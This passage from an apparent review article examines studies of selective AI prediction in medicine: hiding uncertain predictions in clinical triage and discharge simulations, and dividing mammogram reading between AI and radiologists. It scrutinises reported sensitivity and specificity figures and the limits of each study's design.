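At triage the model did better than the clinicians, and hiding predictions lost nearly all of its benefit. This may be partly because the auditor was trained on predictions divided into a more certain and a less certain half, so it probably hid many of them. A simpler auditor, based on logistic regression, kept somewhat more of the benefit (0.784 and 0.811). At discharge the clinicians did better than the model, and hiding predictions protected them from a model that would have worsened their performance. Even so,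 the clinicians in Boston did best with no model. Only the Vanderbilt discharge results favour selective prediction over both alternatives.

The last two columns use the same type of auditor and differ only in what it was meant to detect. The largest gap between them is 0.005. Brown and colleagues also found that hiding uncertain predictions often gave the fairest results across groups defined by race, age and sex. This fairness is a better reason to use uncertainty here than performance is.

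Brown and colleagues present the simulation as an inexpensive way to screen ideas before a trial, and say that real clinicians may respond differently. In the simulation, hiding a prediction leaves the clinician's original decision unchanged. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, however, clinicians missed more treatments when predictions were hidden than they had without AI, so the simulated results for hiding predictions may be too favourable.

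### Two ways to divide the mammograms

In breast screening, an AI model can hand over difficult cases with little harm. Two radiologists already read every mammogram in the Netherlands, so the cases the model leaves to them get the same attention as before. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 2025 study by Verboom and colleagues in which an AI model decided alone when it was confident and the rest went to two radiologists. The study used 41,469 screening examinations from 2003 to 2018.

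According to Radiology Business' *‘Hybrid’ AI reading strategy cuts radiologists’ mammography workload by nearly 40%*, the hybrid strategy reduced radiologists' workload by about 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. It saves time without radiologists having to get better at hard cases, but it relies on the AI being right when it is confident.

The uncertainty score came from the model, but it may depend little on the spread of the model's predictions. Healthcare in Europe reports that the chosen measure was the entropy of the average cancer score for the most suspicious region, which amounts to the model's ordinary confidence. The results also come from applying the method to past examinations. Radiologists who knew that the AI's result was uncertain for every mammogram they were reading might read differently, in either direction. The researcher quoted by RSNA, the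 radiology society that published the study, said "We're not there yet" when asked about sending women home based on the AI's result alone.

*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, October 2026) reversed the arrangement by letting the AI make the decision when the radiologist was uncertain. Four junior radiologists in Iran, with two to five years' experience of mammography, each read 300 examinations, 60 of them from women with cancer. They recorded a first opinion, saw the AI's output and could then revise their opinion. The researchers counted a score as uncertain if it meant that the images were incomplete or that a lesion was probably benign but needed follow-up.

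The radiologists' readings were real, but the researchers simulated the handover afterward by replacing each uncertain answer with the AI's verdict. They did not use the AI's own uncertainty, so the study provides no evidence about a posterior.

Ahmadinejad and colleagues emphasise a count in which sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose from 54.8% without AI to 70.5% with this strategy, and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) rose from 83.6% to 91.1%. The results table and discussion report the 91.1% for this strategy, but the abstract reports it for a different one, which takes the more worrying of the radiologist's and the AI's opinions.

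The gain in sensitivity depends heavily on how uncertain answers are scored. The unaided sensitivity of 54.8% seems to be calculated with no credit for uncertain answers. A second count in the same table takes them into account, and unaided sensitivity is then 67.3%. The rise to 70.5% is no longer statistically significant on this count, and radiologists who saw the AI's output but kept their own uncertain answers also reached 70.5%. Specificity still improved, from 87.3% to 91.1%, so the reduction in false alarms is the better-supported benefit.

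The researchers also left out examinations that expert radiologists had originally scored as probably benign and needing follow-up. Experts had therefore mostly found the junior radiologists' uncertain cases clearer, and the AI might do less well on mammograms that experts also find unclear.
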